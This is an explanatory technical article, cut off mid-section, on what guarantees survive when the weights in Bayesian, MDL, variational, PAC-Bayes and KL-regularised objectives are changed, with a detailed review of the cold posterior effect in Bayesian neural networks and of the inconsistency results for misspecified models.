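# What theoretical guarantees survive when principled training objectives are reweighted by hand

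## Weighted training objectives and the kinds of guarantee they carry

A training objective is the quantity a learning algorithm minimizes or maximizes. In machine learning it often has two terms: one measures how badly a model does on the data or the task, and the other measures how far the model has moved from a starting point. A weight sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Bayesian learning, minimum description length and the variational bounds behind many generative models take this weight from theorems, which are proved for a weight of exactly one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way to fine-tune language models, rests on a proof that holds at any positive weight.

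People often choose the weight by trial and error. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists papers on Bayesian neural networks that used values between 1/2 and 1/100,000 for a weight that the theory sets to one. The theorem behind an objective usually provides more than one guarantee, and changing the weight can break some of them but rarely breaks them all.

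### The basic terms

A hypothesis is one fully specified candidate, such as a setting of all the parameters of a network or a value of p in "this coin lands heads with probability p". Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, called the posterior, by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to one.

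The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the average of log(q(h)/p(h)) over h drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under p.

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it in an agreed code. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) explains that codes and priors are interchangeable, since a hypothesis with a codeword of L bits has prior 2^−L. A shorter description therefore means a higher prior. A reward is a numerical score for a model's output. For language models, it often comes from a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer.

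### One identity behind the objectives

Let p be a prior, let loss(h) be any score for which lower is better, and let w be a positive number. The objective is

(expected loss under q) + w · KL(q, p)

and the problem is to find the distribution q that makes it smallest. The solution is a reweighted prior:

g(h) = p(h) · exp(−loss(h)/w) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. The logarithm of g(h) is log p(h) − loss(h)/w − log Z. Put this into the definition of KL(q, g), and the result is KL(q, p) + (expected loss under q)/w + log Z. Multiply by w and rearrange:

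(expected loss under q) + w · KL(q, p) = w · KL(q, g) − w · log Z

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q, g) is zero when q equals g and positive otherwise. So g is the only minimiser, and the objective's minimum is −w · log Z. For the same reason, if the algorithm can search only a restricted family of distributions, such as bell curves, perfect optimisation leads it to the member of that family closest to g in KL divergence.

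Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves the identity in essentially this way and credits the finite case to Kullback and the general one to Donsker and Varadhan. Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry*, trace it through statistical mechanics, generalised Bayesian inference and variational inference, and add a converse: the KL divergence is the only penalty that gives a sharp bound of this form. Changing the weight is therefore a milder step than changing the penalty. Dividing the whole objective by w gives an objective with weight one and loss(h)/w in place of loss(h), so the original theorem still applies to the rescaled loss.

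The algebra still holds for the rescaled loss, but exp(−loss/w) is generally no longer a probability of the data. If the original loss was the negative logarithm of a probability, then exp(−loss/w) is that probability raised to the power 1/w, and such powers do not generally sum to one over the possible outcomes. For a fair coin and w = 1/10, heads and tails each get 0.5 to the tenth power, which makes about 0.002 in total.

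Most of the objectives in this field are cases of the identity, with different things in the slots:

| Method | q is a distribution over | Loss | Starting point p | w | Best q, up to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered posterior | model parameters | −log likelihood of all the data | prior | 1/η | prior × likelihood^η |
| Variational encoder | hidden variables of one data point | −log probability of the data point given them | prior over hidden variables | β | prior × likelihood^(1/β) |
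| PAC-Bayes posterior | predictors | average training loss | prior | 1/γ | prior × exp(−γ × training loss) |
| KL-regularised policy | outputs | −reward | reference policy | β | reference policy × exp(reward/β) |

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, distinguish two versions of the tempered posterior. The version in the table raises only the likelihood to the power η. The other, called a "cold" posterior, divides the entire log-posterior by a temperature T, so the prior is also raised to the power 1/T. The identity covers this version too, with w = T and a prior that has already been raised to the power 1/T.

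A variational autoencoder has a decoder, which turns hidden variables into a data point such as an image, and an encoder, which maps the data point to a distribution over the hidden variables. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) uses the calculus of variations to derive the best encoder for the version with a KL weight β. The table lists this encoder.

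The result is equally firm for policies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the language model before fine-tuning as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) covers whole sequences of an agent's states and is the rearrangement above with the sign reversed. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, on the conditions that β is positive, rewards have an upper limit, and the policy puts no probability on outputs that the reference policy never produces. Fan also notes that practical algorithms mostly optimise surrogates for this objective, so the formula describes the target but not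 necessarily the trained model.

When q must put all its probability on a single hypothesis h, the objective reduces to a two-part code. The KL divergence from q to the prior is then log(1/p(h)), as Alquier works out for the finite case, and this is the description length of h. The objective becomes the description length of the data given h plus λ times the description length of h.

### Where the theorem's weight comes from

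In Bayesian learning, the product rule of probability sets the weights on the prior and the likelihood. The joint probability of a hypothesis and the data is the prior times the likelihood, each to the first power. Conditioning on the data only divides this product by a constant, so both exponents stay at one.

A two-part code gives its parts equal weight because both are measured in bits. The sender first transmits a hypothesis, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data. Zhu and Srebro study classifiers with two labels, where the second part lists which labels the classifier gets wrong. With 1,000 labels and 50 errors, this list takes about 282 bits. If λ is the weight on the classifier's description length, then at λ = 1 a classifier whose description is 30 bits longer lowers the total if it removes seven of the errors. At λ = 2 it has to remove fourteen, and the total is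 the length of a message that describes the classifier twice. Below λ = 1, the codewords for the classifiers can be too short for any code that a receiver could decode.

The weight in the variational bound comes from the identity itself. If w = 1 and the loss is the negative log-probability of a data point given its hidden variables, then Z is the model's likelihood for that point, averaged over the prior, and the objective with its sign reversed is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the log-likelihood exceeds the ELBO by exactly the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. At any other weight, Z no longer equals the model's likelihood.

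KL-regularised reinforcement learning has no counterpart to these arguments. Rewards have no natural unit, and doubling every reward along with β leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem holds for any β above zero, and choosing β amounts to deciding how much evidence one point of reward provides. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian perspective offers limited guidance on such choices.

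PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") also allows a range of weights. Its bounds limit the error on new data in terms of the training error, and the bound Alquier starts from holds for any positive weight γ chosen independently of the data.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A *bound on the value* is a guarantee about the objective's value. If the ELBO for an image is −100, the model's log-likelihood for that image is at least −100, regardless of the encoder's quality. Such a bound may still hold when a weight is changed in one direction but not the other. The ELBO subtracts a KL term that is never negative, so raising that term's weight above 1 can only lower the objective, which remains a lower bound, but reducing the weight below 1 can raise the objective above the log-likelihood.

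An *identity of the optimum* is a guarantee about which distribution is optimal. For example, if one text's reward exceeds another's by β · log 2, the optimum of KL-regularised training exactly doubles the first text's odds relative to the second, compared with the reference policy. This kind of guarantee holds at every weight in the sense that the formula for the optimum g includes w. But the optimum is the Bayesian posterior only at η = 1, so the results statisticians have proved for that posterior are guaranteed to apply only at that weight.

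A *bound for every candidate* holds for all models at once, however anyone trained them. Alquier's bound says that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of n training examples, every distribution q over predictors satisfies

expected true loss ≤ expected training loss + γC²/(8n) + (KL(q, prior) + log(1/ε))/γ

where C is the largest possible loss. To put numbers on it, take 1,000 classifiers with equal prior probability, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01. The best γ is about 960, and then every one of the classifiers has a true error rate at most 2.4 percentage points above its training error rate. Choose a γ ten times too large and the margin grows to about 12 points. That is a much worse guarantee, and still a valid one.

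*Convergence with data* means that the learned model approaches the best available one as the sample grows. For example, an estimate of a coin's bias approaches the true bias with more tosses. For this guarantee, how the weight changes with the sample size matters more than its value at any one size. A fixed weight may be enough, or the weight may have to grow, but not too fast.

These guarantees can conflict within a single formula, as a bound in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) illustrates. The paper takes the negative log-likelihood as the loss and assumes that it stays between two limits, a and b. The bound holds for every distribution q at both γ = n and γ = √n. With γ = n, the distribution that minimises the bound is exactly the Bayesian posterior, but the bound contains a term of (b − a)²/2 that never shrinks as data is added. With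 γ = √n, the whole margin above the training loss goes to zero for any fixed q, but the minimiser becomes a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power 1/√n.

### A coin at two weights

Take a coin of unknown bias p, a uniform prior over p, and 7 heads in 10 tosses. The likelihood is p⁷(1 − p)³, and the posterior is the Beta(8,4) distribution, with mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.131. Now raise the likelihood to the power 10, which is the same as setting w = 1/10. It becomes p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, and the posterior is Beta(71,31), with mean 0.696 and standard deviation 0.045. That is the certainty of 100 tosses, from 10. (The prior is flat, so a temperature of T = 1/10 gives the same result; Wenzel and colleagues describe such a temperature as equivalent to replicating the data 1/T times.)

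The forecast for the next toss has barely changed, but the stated confidence has risen a great deal. The chance that the coin favours tails is 11% under Beta(8,4) and below one in 30,000 under Beta(71,31). Anyone who relied on the second figure would be badly overconfident, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time.

Reweighting can also break the lower bound. The model's log marginal likelihood for this sequence of tosses is −7.19, which is the maximum of the ELBO at w = 1. At w = 1/10, the reweighted objective rises as high as −6.33, so it is no longer a lower bound. At w = 2, its maximum is −7.68, so it is still a lower bound, but a loose one.

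The posterior mean still converges to the true bias of the coin for any fixed η. With h heads in n tosses it is (ηh + 1)/(ηn + 2), which approaches the true bias as n grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) cites earlier proofs that, more generally and under regularity conditions, a fixed exponent on the likelihood rescales the variance of the posterior in the limit and leaves its mean unchanged. For η = 10 the standard deviation should shrink by a factor of about 3.2, and in the coin example it has already shrunk by a factor of 2.9.

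McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, extended the point to predictions. They proved that, once the posterior concentrates around the best parameter, all exponents within a fixed positive range give nearly the same forecasts, even when the model is wrong. In simulations with exponents from 0.01 to 100, the distance from the true predictive distribution barely changed for a simple bell-curve model. The exponent can matter more in small samples. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives three tails in a row about 6% of the time, and as the exponent grows, the forecast probability of heads after those tosses approaches zero. Their coin-like simulation still showed some effect of the exponent at 100 observations. They also state that Bayesian neural networks never meet the conditions of the proof, and these are the models for which people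 most often change the exponent.

### Four views of a changed weight

Researchers disagree about what it means when a weight other than the theorem's works better. Wenzel and colleagues treat it as a symptom. They reason that if Bayes' rule is right at temperature one and a colder posterior predicts better, then something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the inference method, and it may be possible to repair it. A second view is that learning theory itself requires a different weight. The sharpest support for this comes from Zhu and Srebro's results on two-part codes, where λ = 1 gives a correct code length but doesn't guarantee convergence to the best classifier. A third view is that nothing has gone wrong, because the reweighted objective is an exact bound for a slightly different model. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) contains the standard example, in which putting a weight β on the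 KL term of an autoencoder with Gaussian noise has the same effect as changing the noise level. Others treat the weight as a setting like any other, to be judged by results. Pitas and Arbel take a position close to this, arguing that scoring Bayesian models on test-set metrics is enough by itself to justify a temperature.

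## The view that a weight other than one points to an error in the model

A short proof supports keeping the temperature at one. Suppose the true parameters are drawn at random from the prior, and the data are drawn at random from the likelihood at those parameters. Then averaging the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities at T = 1, gives the exact distribution f of the next observation given the data so far. Forecasting with a different distribution r raises the expected log loss by KL(f, r), which is never negative, so no other temperature can do better on average.

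The proof holds on average, so a cold posterior can still win a single case by luck. In the earlier coin example, the forecast for heads was 0.667 at T = 1 and 0.696 at T = 1/10. The cold forecast is closer if the true bias is 0.7, and the ordinary one is closer if it is 0.5. A single win for a cold posterior therefore proves little, but a win that recurs across datasets and networks is unlikely to be luck. In that case at least one premise is false: the prior is wrong, the likelihood is wrong, or the algorithm did not compute the posterior.

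Wenzel and colleagues applied this argument to neural networks. They coined the term "cold posterior effect" for the finding that predictions on held-out data are best at some temperature below one.

### Two networks that did better when cold

A Bayesian neural network makes predictions by averaging over many networks drawn from the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues built one from ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and another from a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The ResNet-20 classified images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. The CNN-LSTM classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every parameter had a standard normal prior. They drew networks from the posterior using Langevin dynamics, which amounts to gradient descent with momentum plus random noise. The temperature sets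 the amount of noise. They averaged 27 networks for the photographs and 7 for the reviews.

At T = 1, the image ensemble classified about 88% of the test photographs correctly. A single network trained in the usual way, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reached 92%. The ensemble's accuracy and its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label, both improved markedly below T = 1/10. The improvement held down to T = 1/10,000, where the ensemble also outperformed the single network. The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

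Wenzel and colleagues object to these temperatures because a posterior at temperature T counts every training example 1/T times. At T = 1/10,000, it counts the 50,000 photographs as 500 million. The repeats add no information, so the posterior puts far too much probability on a few networks.

The prior changes as well, because they tempered the whole posterior. At T = 1/10,000 the standard deviation of the normal prior shrinks from 1 to 0.01. Papers that use variational methods usually put a weight below one on the KL term instead, which tempers the likelihood alone. Tempering the whole posterior concentrates probability around its highest point without moving it. When only the likelihood is tempered, the highest point also moves towards the parameters that fit the training data best, because the prior counts for less. With a normal prior, rescaling the prior's variance converts one version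 into the other, but experiments that hold the prior fixed can give different results depending on the version.

### Was the sampler at fault?

A bad sampler could produce the effect by itself, so Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. Langevin dynamics gives each parameter a momentum, and the exact distribution of these momenta is known from theory. If the simulation is accurate, the "kinetic temperature", a summary of the momenta, should fall inside its 99% range 99% of the time. It did 98.9% of the time for the image network and 95.4% for the text network. They also extrapolated to an ensemble of unlimited size, and the image network still had a worse cross-entropy at T = 1 than at cold temperatures. Changing the number of examples per gradient step made little difference.

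Their most telling check used data generated by small networks drawn from the prior. They ran inference with the same prior and likelihood, so every premise of the proof was true. T = 1 then gave the best predictions, and the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method with a step that corrects its errors. The networks had at most three layers of ten units, so the check doesn't show whether the sampler also works on a ResNet.

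Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC at full scale on 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. At T = 1 the Bayesian networks had better accuracy and log-likelihood than both SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On the film reviews they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 was best on both measures. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on the reviews with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, where the original paper had reported about 81%. That considerably weakens the original evidence from text, though they were able to reproduce the image results.

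### Data augmentation

The two teams had treated the photographs differently. Wenzel and colleagues used data augmentation, which means that they randomly flipped and shifted the training images at each pass. Izmailov and colleagues did not. To see whether this mattered, they took the original code and switched augmentation on and off, with two kinds of normalisation inside the network. (Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, which muddies the likelihood. Filter response normalisation treats each image separately.)

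| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| On | Filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Off | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Off | Filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helps in both rows with augmentation and hurts in both rows without it. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test and called it slightly inconclusive. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at T = 0.02, and cross-entropy was practically the same. They still doubted that augmentation was the cause, mainly because the text network showed the effect without any. Izmailov and colleagues could not reproduce that text result.

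It is less clear why augmentation should favour a cold posterior. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that flipped and shifted copies act as extra data, so the posterior should be narrower than the number of original images implies. On this account, setting T = 1 undercounts the evidence, and cooling corrects for this. Wenzel and colleagues, however, show that training with augmentation maximises a lower bound on a proper log-posterior, and they conclude that nobody should adjust the dataset size for it.

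An experiment by Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, favours the extra-data account. Zhang trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Raising the exponent η on the likelihood lowered the sampled networks' average test loss with ordinary augmentation, but increased it with a useless augmentation that scrambled the pixels of the training images. So the effect appeared when the extra images carried real information about the task. Zhang also reports that the effect persisted when Nabarro and colleagues (2022) used a proper likelihood that included augmentation, so augmentation can't be the whole explanation.

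### Labels that are cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Another possible source of the error is the way people build datasets. Aitchison (2021), whose argument Zhang summarises, pointed out that people who curate benchmark datasets tend to keep clear images with reliable labels. A standard classifier's likelihood allows for much more uncertainty about the label than such data contain.

Selecting images by labeller agreement can lead to an exponent above one. Suppose three people label each image independently, and the collection keeps only images on which all three agree. For one image, a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2 for a single labeller. All three then answer "cat" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and "dog" with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The probability that the image enters the collection as a cat is therefore the ordinary likelihood cubed. Multiplying such terms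 over all the images in the collection, and ignoring any information from the discarded images, gives a posterior with η = 3. The tempered posterior is correct in this case, and using η = 1 would be a mistake because it ignores how the images were selected.

If curation is the cause, making the labels noisier should weaken the effect, and according to Zhang, Aitchison found that it does. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) instead replaced the standard likelihood with one that can express how little noise the labels contain. Zhang reports that changes of this kind strongly reduce the effect. In Zhang's own MNIST experiment, doubling the network's outputs before turning them into probabilities, which sharpens the likelihood, reduced the benefit of cooling.

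### The prior, and how much the inference method matters

Researchers use a normal prior over network parameters because it is convenient, and hardly anyone would defend it as a description of their beliefs. Wenzel and colleagues sampled ResNets from their normal prior and ran them on CIFAR-10 images. A typical sampled network gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly every image. This suggests a poor prior, but changing its variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. Fortuin and colleagues (2022) tried priors with heavier tails, which make large parameters less surprising. According to Zhang's account of their results, these priors reduced the effect in fully connected networks but not in convolutional ones.

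Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether the prior matters for inference methods that need little enough compute to be practical. They compared four families of prior (normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) under seven methods on three image collections, with temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth and no data augmentation. One of the methods, the Laplace approximation, was run only with the priors its software supports. Within each method, the curves for the different priors nearly coincided.

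The results depended heavily on the method. Mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating all parameters as independent, showed a strong cold posterior effect. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around a single trained network, gave mixed results. Methods that train a group of networks and push their parameters apart gave fairly stable results across temperatures. Cheng and colleagues link the mean-field result to work by Odgers and others (2026), who showed that this approximation can overestimate the variance of predictions and that cooling partly compensates.

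So the inference method is a leading candidate for the cause of the effect in much of everyday practice, though Wenzel and colleagues had good reason to rule it out in their own experiments. The effect appeared in this study without data augmentation, so augmentation is not necessary for it. The result on priors is limited, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the priors' settings in advance and tested only simple families. They also note that Fortuin and colleagues found priors to matter under sampling but hardly at all under mean-field inference. A rough approximation may hide the difference between a good prior and a bad one.

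### Underfitting

None of these explanations by itself predicts that the posterior should be cold, since a wrong model could just as well require a temperature above one. Zhang argues that misspecification, where no member of the model class matches the process that produced the data, leads to a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits.

The argument concerns tempering of the likelihood alone. Take the total training loss, averaged over the tempered posterior. Its derivative with respect to η is

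−(variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior)

so the training loss always falls as η rises, unless all the hypotheses in play fit equally well. Zhang defines the cold posterior effect as a test loss that falls when η goes slightly above 1. If the effect is present, then, some colder posterior fits both the training data and the test data better than the ordinary one does, and this is what Zhang means by underfitting.

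Much of this follows from the definitions, since the training half of the condition is nearly always true, but it still sorts the cases usefully. Zhang shows this with linear regression, where one can compute the posterior exactly, so sampling error can't explain the results. A cold posterior predicted better when the model assumed more noise than the data contained, and a warm posterior predicted better when it assumed less. In the first case, going from 5 data points to 50 made the effect much weaker. Statisticians who temper to protect against misspecification, as in the SafeBayes method, usually use a warm posterior. A prior can cause underfitting too. On MNIST, an extremely narrow prior produced both a poor fit to the training data and a strong cold posterior effect, and a wider prior largely removed both.

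If underfitting is the problem, larger networks should show less of the effect, and in Zhang's experiments they do. But Wenzel and colleagues found the opposite, with deeper and wider networks doing best at lower temperatures. Zhang attributes the conflict to the two versions of tempering. When the prior is tempered along with the likelihood, the training loss need not fall as the posterior cools, so the underfitting argument doesn't apply. This defence is fair, but it means that underfitting does not explain the experiments that made the effect famous.

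### Is a cold posterior an ordinary posterior in disguise?

A different reply to Wenzel and colleagues is that a cold posterior breaks no rule, because it is the ordinary posterior of another model. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) claimed that a simple change of the likelihood is enough to show this. Wenzel and colleagues reject that argument as wrong. Zhang, extending work by Zeno and others, gives a version that changes the prior as well. For a hypothesis h and an input x, let c(x, h) be the sum of p(y | x, h)^η over all possible labels y. Then define

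new likelihood = p(y | x, h)^η / c(x, h)

new prior ∝ p(h) · c(x₁, h) · c(x₂, h) · … · c(xₙ, h)

The new likelihood sums to one over y, as a likelihood must. Applying Bayes' rule to the new likelihood and the new prior cancels the c terms and leaves the tempered posterior. This works for any positive η, provided the sums (or integrals, if y is continuous) are finite and the new prior can be normalised.

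How much this proves depends on c. In a regression with normally distributed noise of known variance, c is the same for every hypothesis, so tempering leaves the prior unchanged and only divides the noise variance by η. Anyone who thinks they overstated the noise can therefore accept the cold posterior.

In classification, c varies between hypotheses, and the new prior can be extreme. Suppose there are two labels and η = 10. A hypothesis that is certain about an image has c = 1, and one that gives each label a probability of one half has c = 1/512. After ten images, before any labels are seen, the new prior favours a hypothesis that is certain about all of them over an undecided one by a factor of about 10²⁷. The prior also depends on the training inputs, so it changes with each new image. Zhang defends such priors as legitimate because Bayes' rule allows a prior that is conditional on the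 inputs. In the three-labeller example, the prior has a natural interpretation, because c is the probability that the labellers agree. Without an interpretation like this, it is hard to see the prior as anyone's belief.

A further difficulty is that someone who believed the new model would also use its likelihood to predict. In the example above, if the test images had passed the same filter, that person would give "cat" a probability of 0.985. Practitioners usually learn the parameters with the tempered likelihood but predict with the original one, which gives 0.8. This combination isn't the Bayesian forecast of either model. McLatchie and colleagues mention a proposal by Wu and Martin to temper the forecasts as well, which would remove the mismatch.

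### When temperature stops mattering

McLatchie and colleagues prove that the exponent hardly affects forecasts once the posterior has concentrated, even when the model is wrong. Their simulated linear regression with a wrong model also gave a nearly flat curve. Wenzel and colleagues infer from a persistent gain from cooling that there is an error somewhere, but the absence of a gain is little evidence that the model is correct.

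The theorem also implies that when the model is wrong, no fixed exponent can repair its calibration in large samples. Even the model's best parameter setting gives miscalibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities do not match the observed frequencies, and the forecasts at every fixed exponent approach those of that setting as the sample grows.

McLatchie and colleagues suggest that their flat curves and the cold posterior effect are the same phenomenon, and that they have shown it to be far more general than anyone thought, but this seems premature. Their curves level off, whereas cooling ResNet-20 with augmented data raised its accuracy by several percentage points, and their theorem does not cover such networks. A more cautious reading is that a large effect in a large dataset shows that the posterior has not concentrated as the theorem requires, so the prior and the approximation still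 have plenty of influence.

### A test where overconfidence should hurt

In image classification, a posterior that is too narrow does no obvious harm. Reinforcement learning ought to be different, because an agent can use its uncertainty to decide what to try next. van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action. Their agent used Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing a network from the posterior and acting on its estimates for a while. If the posterior narrows too early, such an agent may never try the best action.

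Colder posteriors (lower T) still gave higher scores on four small Atari-like games, even though the team had tuned the agent's settings at T = 1 on one of them. At T = 0 the method reduces to ten separately trained networks, each at its own best fit. These networks did better even on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration. The team used no data augmentation.

They then looked for errors in the model. Standard practice assumes a normal prior, but the parameters of trained networks had heavier tails. A Laplace prior fitted them better and raised the scores at T = 1. A prior learned from networks trained on other tasks raised the scores further and almost closed the gap to T = 0 in three of the four games. Changing the prior made little difference at T = 0, which uses only the single best fit rather than the full posterior. This is what one would expect if the normal prior had been wrong.

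The evidence that the likelihood is wrong is less clear. Standard practice also assumes that errors in the reward estimates follow a normal distribution, and statistical tests rejected this assumption in all 19 environments the team examined. When the team used an error distribution learned separately for each game, T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game but one, where the agent learned nothing. But scores at both temperatures were well below those from correcting the prior alone. A sharply peaked likelihood is also hard to optimise, which may have hurt the T = 0 agent more. The reversal is therefore consistent with a wrong likelihood but is only weak evidence for it.

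### What a cold posterior keeps and what it gives up

Cooling need not reduce predictive accuracy, and in the cases above it often improves it. It can also improve calibration. On both of Wenzel and colleagues' tasks, the cold ensembles' predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies better than those at T = 1. Cold posteriors can also be more robust to corrupted inputs. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC ensemble of 720 networks was excellent on clean photographs but often did worse than a single SGD network on corrupted ones. On handwritten digits with added noise, lowering the temperature to 1/1,000 closed a similar gap.

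If the model is correct, setting T below one makes the posterior understate the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. With a large sample, a 95% interval for a parameter at T = 1 contains the true value 95% of the time. At T = 1/10, the interval is about 3.2 times narrower and contains the true value only 46% of the time. Test-set scores don't reveal this, but it affects any method that uses the spread of the posterior directly. Thompson sampling, for instance, no longer chooses each action in proportion to the probability that it is the best one.

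Keeping T = 1 does not make the posterior's probabilities reliable if the model is wrong. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that a wrong likelihood gives intervals with the wrong coverage even with unlimited data. Changing the temperature can improve the forecasts, but the probabilities regain their meaning only when the underlying error is fixed. That is the main reason to treat a gain from cooling as a symptom of an error in the prior, the likelihood or the inference.

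## The view that the theorem itself calls for another weight

Treating a changed weight as a symptom assumes that someone can find and repair the error in the model. Often nobody can, and the case for a weight of one then depends on what the theorems guarantee for wrong models, which is surprisingly little. Several researchers in learning theory conclude that the prior should count for more than it does in Bayes' rule or an ordinary code. In a two-part code, this means giving the prior term a multiplier λ above 1. Dividing the whole objective by λ shows that this is equivalent to raising the likelihood to a power η = 1/λ below 1.

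### Why a two-part code benefits from a multiplier above one

The argument starts with correct models. Barron and Cover (1991) proved general theorems about when a two-part code finds the true distribution as data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that these theorems hold for every η below 1 but need additional assumptions at η = 1.

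A short calculation shows what goes wrong at one. Suppose the true distribution is a hypothesis h* with a description of L(h*) bits. A wrong hypothesis h gives a shorter total only if

(p_h(data) / p_h*(data))^η ≥ 2^(L(h) − L(h*))

The chance that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. Let A(η) be the largest average of the left side over a single observation, among all hypotheses that differ from the truth by some minimum amount. For n independent observations, the average for each of these hypotheses is then at most A(η)^n. In any decodable code the numbers 2^−L(h) sum to at most one, so adding up the chances over these hypotheses gives at most 2^L(h*) · A(η)^n.

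At η = 1, the true probabilities cancel out of the average and leave the sum of h's probabilities, which is one, so the bound never shrinks with more data. For η between 0 and 1, A(η) is below one and the bound falls exponentially. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 90%, A(1/2) is 0.894, and its hundredth power is about 1 in 70,000.

A useless bound doesn't prove that λ = 1 fails. Zhu and Srebro note that when the model is correct, λ = 1 eventually leads to the best classifier, but no single rate of convergence holds for all problems. If the best classifier has a 10% error rate, the limit they can prove on the error across all problems is 18%.

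Bayesian posteriors behave in much the same way. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe a result by Walker and Hjort (2001) for correct models. If the likelihood is raised to any power η below 1, the posterior converges on the truth as long as the prior puts enough probability near it. At η = 1, the standard proofs also need conditions on the model as a whole. Grünwald and van Ommen, in the supplementary material to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that η can be as close to 1 as anyone likes. The guarantee therefore holds at η = 0.999 without the extra conditions.

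### A good classifier that more data never finds

When the model is wrong, a weight of one can fail outright. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proves this by constructing a learning problem with one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Each input is an endless list of bits, and classifier i answers with bit i. For example, classifier 0, the good one, might be wrong 20% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. On the hard examples, which make up 60% of the total, the bad classifiers' bits are independent coin flips, and on the rest every bad classifier is correct.

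With 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. Any given bad classifier gets all 600 right with probability 2^−600, so one of the first 2^600 or so probably makes no errors. Under a prior that falls only slightly faster than 1/i, naming that classifier takes about 620 bits. The good classifier takes only a few bits to name, but listing its 200 or so errors takes about 717 more, so its total description is roughly 100 bits longer than the lucky classifier's.

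More data makes the problem worse, because each further example adds about 0.72 bits to the good classifier's total but only about 0.6 bits to the total of whichever bad classifier currently fits the data best by chance. The winning classifier keeps changing, but its error rate on new data stays at 30%.

The proof covers the two-part code, the single most probable classifier and the full Bayesian average over classifiers. The largest gap it establishes is about 16 percentage points, when the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time. The standard theorems on Bayesian convergence don't apply because the model is wrong about how errors occur. To turn a classifier into a probability distribution, Grünwald and Langford assume that its errors are pure noise, equally likely on every input. Here the errors are partly predictable. On an easy example, all the other bits agree on the right label, so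 one can tell from the input whether bit 0 is wrong.

The failure persists even if the good classifier starts with a prior probability of 99%, although with a correct model any positive prior probability would be enough to avoid it. The result needs infinitely many classifiers and a prior with a heavy tail, and the gap that Grünwald and Langford can prove shrinks if the prior falls faster. They also concede that Bayesians have mostly used this conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, which their proof doesn't cover.

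### The limiting error at each multiplier

Zhu and Srebro simplified the construction and worked out how bad the result can get at each λ. Their rule is the λ-weighted two-part code, restricted to classifiers that get at least half the training labels right. They drop the distinction between hard and easy examples, so each bad classifier is wrong with probability L′ on every example, independently of the others once the label is fixed.

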